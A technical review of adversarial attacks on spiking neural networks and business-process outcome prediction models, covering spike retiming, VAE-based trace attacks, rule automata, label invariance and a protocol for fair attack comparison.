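The projection first moves A to bin 3, with a probability of 0.55. This blocks B's most probable move, also to bin 3, so B goes to bin 5 with a probability of only 0.10. Staying in bin 4 has a probability of 0.35, but the list contains only moves, so B has to move while the budget lasts. The greedy order also misses a better schedule, which moves A to bin 2 and B to bin 3 with a joint probability of 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175. The chosen schedule has a joint probability of 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055.

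The next round can correct this. Suppose the slopes for the five bins, with the penalties included, are 0, 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average slope weighted by A's probabilities is 1.22. Only bin 2 is above this average, so its φ rises by one and A's other four fall by one. A's probability for bin 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.80. For B the average is 0.46, so φ rises for both bins 2 and 3, and B's probability for bin 3 rises from 0.50 to 0.84. The projection now places B in bin 3 and A in bin 2, which gives 0 1 1 0 0.

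The paper states that attacks often made fewer moves than the budget allowed. This is hard to reconcile with the published procedure, which stops only when the budget or the list runs out. The list is unlikely to run out first, since a gesture recording has about 163,000 occupied bins to choose from and the budget allows only 4,000 moves.

### Success rates by budget

The experiments used N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and DVS-Gesture, which has 11 hand gestures. The attacker knew the target model's parameters, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on binary grids with ten time bins. ResNet18 and VGGSNN are convolutional spiking networks, and SpikingResformer combines a convolutional design with a transformer.

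| Data | Model | All events may shift one bin | 1,000 moves | 2,000 moves | 4,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS-Gesture | ResNet18 | 98.9 | 27.7 | 67.9 | 98.5 |
| DVS-Gesture | VGGSNN | 96.4 | 55.8 | 87.2 | 98.9 |
| DVS-Gesture | SpikingResformer | 92.1 | 43.8 | 90.9 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | ResNet18 | 100 | 26.0 | 42.0 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | VGGSNN | 100 | 25.0 | 46.0 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | SpikingResformer | 100 | 52.0 | 92.0 | 100 |

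The abstract reports a success rate above 90% on DVS-Gesture with fewer than 2% of events moved. This result is for SpikingResformer, where 2,000 moves, or about 1.2% of events, gave a success rate of 90.9%. The rates for the other two networks were below 90% with the same number of moves. The CIFAR10-DVS figures come from only 100 recordings, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. On N-MNIST, 400 moves fooled each of the three networks at least 98.5% of the time, but that is a much larger share of the events.

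Many of the moves affected background events and left the hands and arms largely intact. Events from brightening pixels tended to move later, and events from darkening pixels earlier.

*Time Is All It Takes* does not report a test with random shifts, which can do some damage by themselves, so it is unclear how much of the success with one-bin shifts comes from the search. *Beyond Rate Coding* (2025) found that, at high noise levels, shifting each spike independently harmed spiking networks less than shifting all of a neuron's spikes by the same random amount. Independent random shifts preserve some of the timing between neurons. An attacker can instead choose shifts that destroy the timing the model uses.

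Ordinary sensor noise is a poor model for this attack, although the paper presents the attack as realistic because real sensors have timing errors and delays. Each bin covers a tenth of the recording, so an average event has to move about half a bin, or 5% of the recording, to reach the next one. An event near the edge of its bin needs only a tiny delay, but the attack moves all the events in a bin together. Someone who can edit the recording could do this.

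Shorter bins made the attack much weaker. With 4,000 moves against VGGSNN on the gesture data, its success rate fell from 98.9% with 10 bins to 48.0% with 20 and 13.3% with 40. With shorter bins, a recording has more occupied bins, so the same number of moves changes a smaller part of it.

The attack also works without access to the target model. Schedules computed on VGGSNN with 4,000 moves caused ResNet18 to misclassify 81.0% of the time and SpikingResformer 55.4% of the time. Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder, and succeeded 62.8% of the time against VGGSNN itself.

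### Comparison with attacks that add and delete events

The paper also compares retiming with PDSG-SDA, an attack that adds and deletes events. On gesture recordings with VGGSNN, retiming succeeded 98.9% of the time and PDSG-SDA 85.0%, each with 4,000 changes. However, moving an event empties one bin and fills another, which changes two entries of the grid, while adding or deleting an event changes one. The next table compares the attacks at the same number of changed entries.

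| Changed entries, DVS-Gesture | Retiming, ResNet18 | PDSG-SDA, ResNet18 | Retiming, VGGSNN | PDSG-SDA, VGGSNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27.7 | 82.4 | 55.8 | 67.1 |
| 4,000 | 67.9 | 91.2 | 87.2 | 85.0 |

Counted this way, PDSG-SDA is stronger in three of the four comparisons. Retiming's main advantage is that it preserves event counts.

Retiming also remains more effective than PDSG-SDA against filters. One filter in the paper's tests randomly replaces some recordings with versions smoothed over time. When it replaced 10% of recordings, PDSG-SDA's success rate fell from 100% to 35.5%, but retiming's was still 97.1%. The filter also lowered the model's accuracy on unattacked recordings from 95.1% to 84.0%.

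### What the projection and the penalties contribute

The paper tested the parts of the attack by removing them one at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for VGGSNN on gesture recordings. All final schedules are feasible, including those from the variant that searches using only the expected input.

| Variant | Binary, total shift 8,000 | Binary, 4,000 moves | Counts, total shift 16,000 | Counts, 8,000 moves |
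|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 98.5 | 98.9 | 79.1 | 95.9 |
| Expected input only | 84.3 | 88.6 | 61.5 | 83.1 |
| No penalty for crowded bins | 98.5 | 98.5 | 77.2 | 89.6 |
| No budget penalty | 76.6 | 93.0 | 42.4 | 84.9 |

Using only the expected input during the search cut the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 84.3% under the total-shift budget on binary grids. Dropping the budget penalty cut it further, to 76.6%.

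The search starts with all φ at zero, so each event is equally likely to land in any of the ten bins. This helps explain why the budget penalty matters so much. For about 163,000 events, the expected number of moves is about 147,000, or 37 times a budget of 4,000. The expected total shift is about 540,000 bins, or 67 times a budget of 8,000. Without the penalty, the gradient applies to a recording in which nearly all events would move, while the model receives one with a few thousand moves. The mismatch is larger for the total shift, which fits the larger drop in success under that budget.

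The penalty for crowded bins made almost no difference on binary grids, probably because the projection already resolves most conflicts there. It helped more on count grids.

### Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

Lee and Myung trained a five-bin model on a mixture of original and altered recordings. Its accuracy under the shifting attack rose from 3.0% to 52.8%, while its accuracy on unaltered recordings fell only from 85.0% to 80.7%. Its accuracy was 22.9% when the attack both shifted and added events.

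The same defence reduced accuracy far more when used against spike retiming. On binary gesture grids, VGGSNN's accuracy without an attack fell from 95.1% to between 22.6% and 48.3%, depending on the budget used in training. The model that kept 48.3% accuracy was correct on only 6.3% of recordings under the attack it had been trained against, compared with about 1.4% for the ordinary model.

Count grids gave better results. The next table compares ordinary training with adversarial training at a total shift of 8,000. The figures for ordinary training follow from the model's clean accuracy and the attack's success rates.

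| Attack on count grids | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 68.8 |
| Total shift 2,000 | 80.9 | 64.6 |
| Total shift 4,000 | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| Total shift 8,000 | 42.7 | 54.5 |
| 1,000 moves | 74.3 | 68.4 |
| 2,000 moves | 56.2 | 64.6 |
| 4,000 moves | 30.9 | 55.6 |
| All events may shift one bin | 32.3 | 40.6 |

The ordinary model is still more accurate than the adversarially trained one against the weakest attacks. Adversarial training improves accuracy only when the attacker can make larger changes.

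The attack success rate does not reflect this loss of clean accuracy because it covers only the recordings that the model got right before the attack. A model can therefore look robust even after losing a quarter of its correct answers on clean recordings. *Time Is All It Takes* equates the success rate with 100% minus the accuracy under attack, but its tables follow 1 − (accuracy under attack)/(clean accuracy).

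The ordinary model averaged about 46% accuracy across nine timing attacks, compared with 55% after this adversarial training. Training against attacks that change values or counts instead of timing gave at most 49%. Such training also leaves spiking networks fairly weak against the kind of attack it targets. On CIFAR10-DVS, *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) lists an adversarially trained network with 72% accuracy on unaltered recordings and 19% under PGD.

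Adversarial training against spike retiming used the weaker attack variant from the ablation, which searches with the expected input and applies the projection only at the end. The paper's stated reason is that the projection is slow, although its appendix describes the extra computation as modest. Training with the full attack might give more protection, or it might reduce clean accuracy further.

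### Why binary grids were more fragile than counts

On gesture recordings with VGGSNN, 4,000 moves fooled the binary model 98.9% of the time and the count model 67.4% of the time. Both models were about 95% accurate without an attack, so baseline accuracy does not explain the gap. The pattern is less consistent than the paper suggests, since 200 moves on N-MNIST fooled ResNet18 more often on count grids (86.1%) than on binary ones (78.9%).

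The paper offers three related explanations. First, a binary input records only whether a bin contains any events, so moving a single stray event can switch it on or off. Second, counts change more gradually, and the network's layers smooth those changes further. Third, the totals inside neurons may lie closer to the firing threshold with binary inputs, so a small shift changes which neurons fire. Suppose a line has five events in one bin and one stray event in another. Moving the stray event shifts half of the line's content on a binary grid but only a sixth on a count grid.

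The appendix supports this with an upper bound:

normalised change ≤ c · ‖W‖ · ‖ΔX‖ / σ

Here ΔX is the change in the input, W contains the weights of the first layer, σ is the standard deviation of that layer's values before normalisation, and c is a constant. The argument is that counts produce a larger σ, so the same ΔX has less effect after normalisation.

But the experiments hold the number of moves or the total shift equal, not ΔX. If every occupied bin held five events instead of one, a move would change the input five times as much. With the same weights and no bias, σ would also be five times as large, so the bound would stay the same. A smaller upper bound also does not prove that the actual change is smaller.

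The paper reports a difference in success rates but no measurements of σ, of how close neurons are to their thresholds or of how much the gradients vary, so its explanation remains a hypothesis. Tests with finer bins complicate this explanation. With 40 bins, 4,000 moves fooled the binary model 13.3% of the time, while 8,000 moves fooled the count model 81.7% of the time. The doubled budget prevents a direct comparison, but the advantage of counts may depend on coarse bins.

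### Spreading shifts to neighbouring events

Some newer models skip the grid and process the events as a cloud of points with coordinates x, y and time. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams*, attack such models with ST-ADV, which moves events in all three coordinates and leaves their polarity unchanged. They call its central step diffusion, but it has nothing to do with the diffusion models that generate images. It spreads each event's shift to its neighbours:

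p̃ᵢ = pᵢ + ½ (weighted average of pⱼ over nearby events + weighted average of pⱼ over nearby later events)

Here pᵢ is the shift that the search finds for event i, and each average covers ten neighbours. If pᵢ is 0.02 and the two averages are 0.01 and 0.03, the event moves by 0.02 + ½ (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.04. Nearby events therefore tend to move by similar amounts.

ST-ADV fooled three point-based models on three datasets every time. C&W, an older attack without diffusion, succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. The benefit of ST-ADV is that it changes the input less. On gesture recordings, its L2 distance was half that of C&W for one model (0.35 against 0.69) but only 10% lower for another (1.02 against 1.13). Removing the diffusion step from the attack on the second model raised the distance to 1.16, so the step accounts for the improvement there.

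The search itself limits a different distance, the average gap between each altered event and the nearest original event. An event that moves exactly onto another event's original position therefore adds nothing to this average, however far it moved.

ST-ADV has no step like the projection in spike retiming. Its search treats pixel coordinates, which are whole numbers, as continuous, and the published procedure never rounds them. Ren and colleagues limit their claim to the model's continuous input and do not claim that a sensor could produce the altered events. Their 100% success rate is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on recordings with whole-number pixel positions. The success rate on gesture recordings also fell from 100% to 43% when a defence kept only a random sample of the events.

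## Keeping an altered sequence possible and correctly labelled

Spike retiming has only three rules, so it can enforce them exactly. A bank's loan procedure or a hospital's protocol has many more, some of which may be unwritten. Altering a trace can also change its correct label, in which case the model is right to change its prediction and the attack has failed.

### Four requirements

An altered trace should differ from the original in few places, resemble real traces, obey the rules of the system that produces them, and keep its correct label. A trace can meet any three of these conditions and fail the fourth. For example, suppose an attacker may make at most two edits to Tom's trace, E I D C, and the bank forbids a Credit Check (C) before Document Verification (D). Changing the trace to E I C D stays within the edit limit but breaks the bank's rule.

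| Altered trace | What fails | Assumed facts about the bank |
|---|---|---|
| E I D C I D C | Few changes: it takes three insertions | The bank often repeats these steps before it rejects someone |
| E I D C C | Resemblance: no past trace looks like this | The rules allow a second Credit Check, and Tom would still be rejected |
| E I C D | Rules: the check comes too early | Many old traces have this order, from before the bank banned it |
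| E I D D | Label: the correct answer is now acceptance | The bank verifies documents twice only for people it goes on to accept |

Some checks, such as the perplexity scores used on bank transactions, measure only whether a sequence looks ordinary. This is easy to mistake for checking that the sequence follows the rules. A trace of 40 events can look very ordinary even though one forbidden pair makes it impossible.

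Rosenberg and colleagues describe an attack that adds system calls to a malicious program's activity. The attack may insert ExitProcess() in the middle, which would stop the program before it does any harm.

### Label invariance

Stevens and colleagues state the label requirement as three conditions. For an original trace σ with correct label y, an altered trace σ′ with correct label y′, and a model f,

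f(σ) = y, f(σ′) ≠ f(σ), and y′ = y

An attack succeeds if the model was right at first, its prediction changed, and the correct label stayed the same. An attacker can test the first two conditions by running the model, but testing the third requires the correct label of a trace that never happened. The log records that the bank rejected Tom after E I D C, but it contains no decision for Tom after E I D D.

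For some tasks, a formula can determine the correct label of an altered sequence. Five of the prediction tasks in the study come from building-permit logs, where the label depends on whether every "send confirmation receipt" is eventually followed by "retrieve missing data". A case that contains the first activity but never the second breaks this rule. If an attack replaces "send confirmation receipt" with another activity, the case no longer breaks the rule, so its correct label changes. A model that changes its prediction to match would be counted as fooled, even though it is right. The researchers could have checked for such cases by attaching the rest of the original trace to each altered prefix and applying the rule again, but they do not report doing so.

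### Eight attacks on business processes

The study compares eight attacks. Three change activities directly: one replaces the last activity, another replaces every activity, and the third replaces three activities at random positions. The third attack may put an activity in a position only if some trace in the log has that activity there.

The other five use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Like CASCADA, it has an encoder and a decoder, but the VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of a few latent numbers z. The VAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately and to keep the latent numbers close to a standard normal distribution, so that nearby points decode to plausible sequences. Stevens and colleagues trained a separate VAE for each class, for example one on prefixes of accepted applications and another on prefixes of rejected ones.

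- **Projection** first makes one of the three direct changes, then passes the result through the encoder and decoder for the original class. The decoder is supposed to turn an odd trace into one that is typical of the class. This gives three attacks.
- **Latent sampling** encodes the unaltered prefix, draws z = μ + ε · σ with random noise ε, and decodes it. If μ is 0.4, σ is 0.1 and the noise is 1.5, the latent number becomes 0.55.
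- **Latent gradient steps** also start from the unaltered prefix, but move z along the target model's gradient until the prediction changes, while keeping z close to its starting point.

Each method produces several candidates and keeps the one whose encoding is closest to the original's. The decoder can end a sequence early or late, so the last five attacks can change a prefix's length.

Stevens and colleagues tested the attacks on 11 prediction tasks. Three use a Dutch bank's log of 4,685 loan applications (BPIC2012), five use the permit logs of five Dutch municipalities (BPIC2015), and three use the records of 782 hospital patients with signs of sepsis. The target models were logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost (another method that combines decision trees) and LSTMs. Only the LSTMs received the activities in order, while the other models received counts. The gradient attack ran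 only on the LSTMs. They used the earliest 80% of cases for training and the rest for testing.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with the average number of edits in brackets. An edit here can also be a swap of two neighbouring events.

| Attack | All tasks | Loans | Permits | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last event | 12.17 | 14 (1.0) | 3 (1.0) | 24 (1.0) |
| Three events | 13.83 | 12 (3.0) | 6 (3.0) | 28 (3.0) |
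| All events | 38.05 | 41 (29.4) | 38 (26.0) | 35 (11.5) |
| Latent gradient steps | 33.17 | 53 (16.0) | 4 (6.5) | 45 (5.3) |
| Last event, projected | 45 | 66 (31.1) | 38 (24.1) | 33 (7.4) |
| Three events, projected | 50.08 | 66 (31.1) | 37 (23.6) | 45 (9.6) |
| All events, projected | 49.04 | 66 (31.1) | 37 (23.6) | 46 (9.6) |
| Latent sampling | 50.17 | 66 (31.1) | 38 (24.3) | 48 (9.9) |

The paper calls latent sampling the most successful attack, but it beats the projected three-event attack by only 0.09 percentage points. On the loan data, projection and latent sampling make about 31 edits to prefixes that average 31 events, and on average only the first four events stay the same, although the paper describes the changes these two attacks make as fairly small and hard to notice.

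### The decoder may do most of the work

On the loan data, the result is 31 edits whether an attack changes one event, three events or all of them before projection. Latent sampling, which changes no events before encoding, gives the same result. If the decoder reproduced its input faithfully, changing one event would produce about one edit, so almost all of the 31 edits must come from encoding and decoding.

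The lengths also suggest poor reconstruction. The original loan prefixes average 31 events and the decoded ones 39, just below the maximum of 40. Permit prefixes shrink from an average of 26 events to 12, so at least 14 of their roughly 24 edits are deletions. The permit logs are hard to learn from, since each has only 577 to 1,328 traces, more than 300 activities, and almost no two traces alike.

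The decoded prefixes are far from the originals even by the VAE's own measure. On the loan data, the average distance between the encodings of the original and altered prefixes was about 0.02 for projection, latent sampling and direct replacement of every event, but only 0.001 for direct replacement of the last event. Stevens and colleagues call it counterintuitive that projection increases this distance, but a decoder whose output depends little on the details of its input would explain the increase.

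The same explanation fits the effect of length. Projection and latent sampling succeeded more often on longer prefixes, even though a small change might be expected to matter less in them. Longer sequences are harder to reconstruct, so the decoder is more likely to alter them. The sepsis data are a partial exception because the initial change had some effect. Projection succeeded 33% of the time when one event in the prefix had been changed and 46% when all had been.

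A control test could settle the question by passing each unaltered prefix through the encoder and decoder without noise and counting how many predictions change. Stevens and colleagues do not report this test. If close to 66% of predictions changed on the loan data, the initial changes and the random noise would contribute almost nothing.

Most of these methods also alter prefixes without searching for a model's mistakes. Stevens and colleagues call all of them except the gradient attack model-agnostic, meaning that the altered prefixes can be used to test any model. Their published algorithm picks the candidate closest to the original, not the one that does the most damage. The success rates therefore show how often predictions change after a rather random rewriting. An attacker who tried many candidates on the target model could succeed more often.

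Only the latent gradient attack uses the target model. It needed only 16 edits to reach a 53% success rate on loans, but its 4% success rate on permits was barely above the 3% for changing the last event. Its rates are not directly comparable with the others because it was tested only on LSTMs, which were the most vulnerable models on average.

### Training by class does not fix the label

Stevens and colleagues argue that projection satisfies label invariance because an altered prefix stays within the distribution of its original class. That would follow if no prefix could belong to both classes, as in the paper's illustration, where the two distributions are perfectly separated. But real classes overlap. For example, the bank rejected Tom and accepted Sarah, even though their first two activities were identical.

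Suppose a prefix makes up 2% of rejected applications and 6% of accepted ones, and the two classes are equally large. The bank then accepts 75% of applications with this prefix. The VAE for rejected applications can still produce it, because some rejected applications have it. If the attack changes Tom's prefix to this one and the model switches to "accepted", the study counts the attack as successful, even though "accepted" is usually the right answer for this prefix. A better test would compare how probable the altered prefix is under both VAEs and keep it only if the original class is clearly more likely.

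The high success rate is a reason to doubt that the decoded prefixes are typical of their class. Suppose a model classifies 75% of real rejected prefixes correctly. If the decoder produced prefixes with the same distribution, the model would misclassify about 25% of them. The attacks start only from prefixes that the model classified correctly, so at most 25 out of 75, or one third, could succeed. By the same calculation, a 66% success rate would require a model that is wrong on about 40% of real prefixes. This is unlikely for the models in the study, which on average ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 80% to 85% of the time. It is more likely that the decoder produces prefixes that are rare among real applications of that class.

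### Counting broken rules

The paper also states that its latent attacks respect the constraints of real processes, but it reports no direct check of any rule. Related work by the same group, *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (Stevens, De Smedt and colleagues, 2024), also takes gradient steps in the latent space of an LSTM-based VAE, but it does count violations.

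A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that changes a model's prediction, meant to show a person what would have had to be different. The search is much like the search for an attack, except that the correct label should change along with the prediction. A useful explanation for Tom is a trace after which the bank really would grant the loan. Methods that keep counterfactuals possible can therefore help an attacker, but they do not keep the label fixed, as an attack requires.

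The researchers mined rules from the logs in a language called Declare, which has templates such as "B occurs only after A". They kept only rules that held without exception, and separated those that held for all traces from those that held only for traces with the desired outcome. In one sepsis task, every trace starts with registration in the emergency room, but registration was always followed by admission to a normal ward only among patients who did not go to intensive care.

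Without any penalty for broken rules, an average of 44.41% of the counterfactuals across nine logs obeyed all the mined rules, and none did on the loan log. Decoding from a learned latent space therefore does not by itself ensure that traces are valid. The rate for adversarial attacks may differ, because the counterfactuals also had to follow the rules of the desired class, which an adversarial trace need not do.

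Adding penalties for broken rules raised the share on the loan log from 0% to 34.93%. The paper gives the new average over all logs as 55.78%, but the nine values in its table average 48.16%, so the improvement was small. The share fell on four of the nine logs. One possible reason is that the penalty, as printed, adds one for each broken rule. A count has no useful slope, so the penalty cannot guide a gradient search unless the program smooths it.

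Class-specific rules could give some evidence about the label. If every accepted application in the log follows a rule and Tom's altered trace breaks it, the bank would probably still reject him. This evidence is stronger when the log has more cases of that class. The sepsis log in the counterfactual study has 85 patients who went to intensive care. A rule that holds for all 85 could still fail for up to about 3.5% of future intensive care patients, at the 95% confidence level.

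### An ordering rule as an automaton

The position limit in the three-event attack is the simplest kind of rule check, and it can miss violations. Suppose the log contains only E I D C and E D C I, both of which verify the documents (D) before the credit check (C). Credit Check has occurred in third position, so the attack may change E I D C to E I C C. Every activity is still in a position where it has occurred before, but nobody verifies the documents.

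A finite automaton can check the order of activities. It is always in one of a few states and moves between them as it processes each activity. Three states are enough to check that Document Verification happens at some point and that no Credit Check comes before it.

| Current state | After E or I | After D | After C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Satisfied | Broken |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
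| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The automaton starts in Waiting. Tom's trace ends in Satisfied, while E I C D and E I C C end in Broken. A prefix such as E I ends in Waiting, which does not violate the rule because Document Verification can still follow. An attack on a prefix therefore only has to avoid states from which the trace can no longer satisfy the rule, whereas an attack on a complete trace has to end in an accepting state, which here is Satisfied.

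*Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) builds such automata into a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly changes the best candidates. It expresses the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "until" and "eventually", and automatically converts them to an automaton.

Buliga and colleagues' method allows a replacement only if it takes the automaton from the same state to the same next state as the original activity. In Tom's trace, the first two activities can each be E or I, the third has to stay D, and the fourth can be anything. The automaton then passes through the same states as before, so it must end in Satisfied. They prove that, for any rule in their logic, if the original trace satisfies the rule, a trace altered this way does too.

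The guarantee excludes many valid traces. Of the 256 possible sequences of four activities, 120 obey the rule, but the method can reach only 16 of them from Tom's trace. It cannot reach E D D C, for example, because the automaton would get to Satisfied one step early. A stricter version exchanges only activities that do not appear in the rule, which leaves four sequences. Both versions also apply a position limit, which can exclude more sequences, and neither can insert or delete events.

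The search becomes more restricted as the rules mention more activities. In tests on another loan log, BPIC2017, with rules that mentioned half of all activities, the strict version changed an average of 1.06 events per counterfactual, compared with 7.11 for an ordinary genetic algorithm. The strict version's counterfactuals were also much more alike, with an average difference between them of 0.11 instead of 0.61. Few edits are normally desirable in an attack, but here the number was low because the rules left few other changes to choose from.

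Checking candidates only after generating them took longer. On BPIC2012, with rules that again mentioned half of the activities, repeating each random change until the trace obeyed the rules took 1,500 seconds, compared with 780 for the version that follows the automaton's states and 451 for the strict version. *FraudBench* found that applying rules during the search had a similar advantage on loan records.

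The ordinary genetic algorithm obeyed the rules in 80% to 99% of cases on average, depending on how many activities the rules mentioned. Its score was supposed to include compliance. Lower scores are otherwise better, but the printed formula, with the weight used in the tests, adds 0.5 for obeying the rules. If the program does the same, it rewards violations, and a corrected version might comply more often. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) also adapts a genetic algorithm's scoring and random changes to such rules, and reports better compliance with no loss on the usual quality measures.

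### Soft states and their gradients

A genetic algorithm needs no gradients, but the relaxed attacks on event sequences do, and an automaton normally provides none. Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*, solve this by letting the automaton be in several states at once, with a share for each:

qₜ = Σⱼ pₜ[j] · (qₜ₋₁ · T[j])

Here qₜ is the list of state shares after event t, pₜ[j] is the share of activity j in that event, and T[j] is a table of zeros and ones showing where activity j leads from each state. Suppose the attacker considers a mixture of activities at the second and third positions of Tom's trace.

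| After this event | Waiting | Satisfied | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% I, 10% C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 70% D, 30% C | 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The rule holds with a share of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Moving one percentage point from Credit Check to Document Verification at the third position raises this share by 0.009, so the search has a gradient to follow. An attacker could add −log 0.63, or about 0.46, to the loss as a penalty for risking a violation.

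The soft automaton's result for a mixture has an exact meaning for real events, unlike a neural network's output. If the attacker draws an activity at each position independently according to the shares, on average 63% of the resulting traces obey the rule. Rounding can still produce a forbidden trace, so the attacker has to run the ordinary automaton on the final events.

Mezini and colleagues use the soft automaton to train models that predict the rest of a trace, rather than to attack such models. They draw each predicted activity with Gumbel-softmax to keep the mixtures from becoming too vague. They also add a symbol for the end of the trace, because a rule that something must eventually happen can be broken only when the trace ends.

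Their preparations show how easily random changes break rules. They started with traces that obeyed between 7 and 56 mined rules, depending on the log, and replaced some activities at random. With 10% of activities replaced, 51% to 80% of traces still obeyed all the rules, but with 40% replaced, only 4% to 35% did. An attack that replaces every event without checking the rules would presumably leave almost no valid traces in such logs.

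After ordinary training on data with 40% of activities replaced, the predicted traces obeyed the rules 58.9% of the time on sepsis records, 90.5% on a log of IT problems and 79.6% on travel permits. Adding the automaton's penalty raised these rates to at least 99.8% and left the predictions about as similar to the real traces as before. The test favoured the method, however, because the researchers mined the rules from the test set and removed every trace that broke them from both the training and test data. An attacker who infers rules from other data will miss some and include others that do not always hold.

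### Rules without an automaton

Converting a rule to an automaton can, in the worst case, produce a number of states that grows doubly exponentially with the rule's length, but the automata for common Declare rules are much smaller. Mezini and colleagues needed only 6 to 13 states to represent all the rules of a log together.

*T-ILR* (2025) avoids the conversion by giving each part of a rule a truth value between 0 and 1 and combining these values directly, with the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". In the example above, the statement that the second event is not a Credit Check has a truth value of 0.9, and the statement that the third is Document Verification has a truth value of 0.7. The minimum is 0.7, compared with 0.63 for the soft automaton. A small change at the second position does not affect the minimum, so the gradient is nonzero only at the third. The 0.7 is also not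 the probability that a trace drawn from the mixtures would obey the rule.

*Time to Reason* (2026) compares this approach with methods based on fuzzy and probabilistic automata, and also adopts direct rule evaluation. For an attacker, the choice matters mainly during the search, because all the methods give the same result on definite events, where every truth value is zero or one.

### Traces that a simulator can produce

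Rules about order can also miss dependencies between events. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose organ failure causes a cardiac arrest. Deleting only the cardiac arrest from the record may change a model's prediction, but the record then contains the organ failure without the arrest it caused. Similarly, without Document Verification, the later steps in Tom's trace might have happened differently.

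Yaacov and colleagues consider only altered traces that a simulator of the process can generate. The user can supply the simulator or derive one from the log. The simulator produces traces similar to a given one, and the method looks for the smallest sets of changed events that lead to a different prediction. The method is meant to explain predictions, but an attacker could pick out the simulated traces that the model gets wrong. Because the simulator generates whole traces, later events can change along with earlier ones.

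They tested the method on 22 datasets with up to 130,000 traces, some as long as 1,800 events, so it is practical for large logs. The method's validity depends on the simulator. A simulator derived from a log can repeat the log's errors and may exclude rare but possible traces, which a model is most likely to get wrong.

A simulated trace also needs a correct label. A simulator that continues each case to its outcome can supply one, but that is only one possible outcome for the prefix. Running the simulator many times from the same altered prefix would show how often each outcome follows. If Tom's altered prefix led to rejection in 95 of 100 runs and the model switched its prediction to "accepted", the model would very probably be wrong. If only 55 of the runs ended in rejection, the same switch would be little evidence of how robust the model is.

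## Comparing attacks fairly

A published success rate depends on the attack, the inputs, the budget, the attacker's access to the model and how the study counts successes. Comparing rates from different studies therefore rarely shows which attack is stronger. Even within one study, using a different measure can reverse the ranking.

### A test protocol

Seven steps remove the most common sources of unfairness.

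1. Attack only inputs that the model first gets right. Otherwise the model's own errors can count as successes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) define success this way in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of altered texts.
2. Round before scoring. The target model should receive only real events, sorted by time and without null events, so that the relaxation gap counts against the attack. If one attack gets 100 random draws per input, the others should get 100 tries too.
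3. Give every attack the same budget for each sequence. The budget should limit the changes and also how often the attacker may run the model. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, compare attacks on text classifiers at three such query limits, and they include the queries that an attack spends on finding its starting point.
4. Report success at several budgets. One attack may lead when it can change one event and another when it can change four.
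5. Include random changes and a strong discrete search. Random changes show how much damage any disturbance does, and the search shows whether gradients improve on simply trying real events. Fursov and colleagues write that their attacks on bank clients do about as well as a greedy search, but their results tables have no row for that search.
6. Vary the substitute model's training data and architecture, and train each model several times. An attack that works through a near copy of the target may fail through a different model, and a single training run may be a fluke.
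7. Report validity alongside success. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a "real" success rate, which counts an attack only if readers would think that the sentence has kept its meaning. For an event sequence, the equivalent is to count a success only if the sequence obeys the rules and keeps its correct label.

Counting only valid successes can change how attacks rank. If one attack succeeds on 80% of inputs but only half of those successes are valid, its real success rate is 40%. An attack that succeeds on 50% of inputs, with 90% of those successes valid, does better, at 45%.

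### Each metric has its own winner

Fursov and colleagues' 2021 results on the Age 1 data show how much a comparison of attacks depends on the metric. The target and substitute models were both GRUs.

| Attack | Could a client do it? | Normalised accuracy drop | Predictions changed | Average edits | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, gradient | No | 0.45 | 51% | 1.79 | 0.04 |
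| Replacement, sampling | No | 0.09 | 55% | 12.87 | 0.07 |
| Appended, gradient | Yes | 0.13 | 53% | 4 | 0.07 |
| Appended, sampling | Yes | 0.26 | 51% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Appended, sampling one at a time | Yes | 0.28 | 55% | 2 | 0.09 |

Gradient replacement scores higher than the appended gradient attack (0.45 against 0.13) on normalised accuracy drop, which divides each success by its number of edits. But the appended attack left slightly fewer predictions unchanged (0.47 against 0.49), lowered the model's confidence more, and is the only one of the two that a client could carry out.

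The appended attack scores only 0.53/4, or 0.13, because it always adds four transactions. If it stopped as soon as the prediction changed, its score would probably rise, even though the client could make the same purchases. The metric therefore depends partly on when an attack stops.

Each of the five attacks changed between 51% and 55% of predictions. This spread is close to the margin of error, so the measure hardly separates them. Their normalised accuracy drops differ by a factor of five, almost entirely because the attacks made different numbers of edits.

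A curve of success rate against edit budget would be more informative than either number, and the published averages partly determine it. Gradient replacement changed 51% of predictions and scored 0.45. If 39% of predictions changed after one edit and the other 12% after two, the score would be 0.39 + 0.12/2 = 0.45. If more than 39% changed after one edit, some of the others must have needed more than two, and the one-edit share can't exceed 45%. Replacement therefore succeeds on 39% to 45% of clients with a budget of one edit, and on at most 51% with a budget of four, compared with 53% for appending. The study does not report the appending attack's one-edit success rate for these two GRUs, so it is unclear whether the two curves cross.

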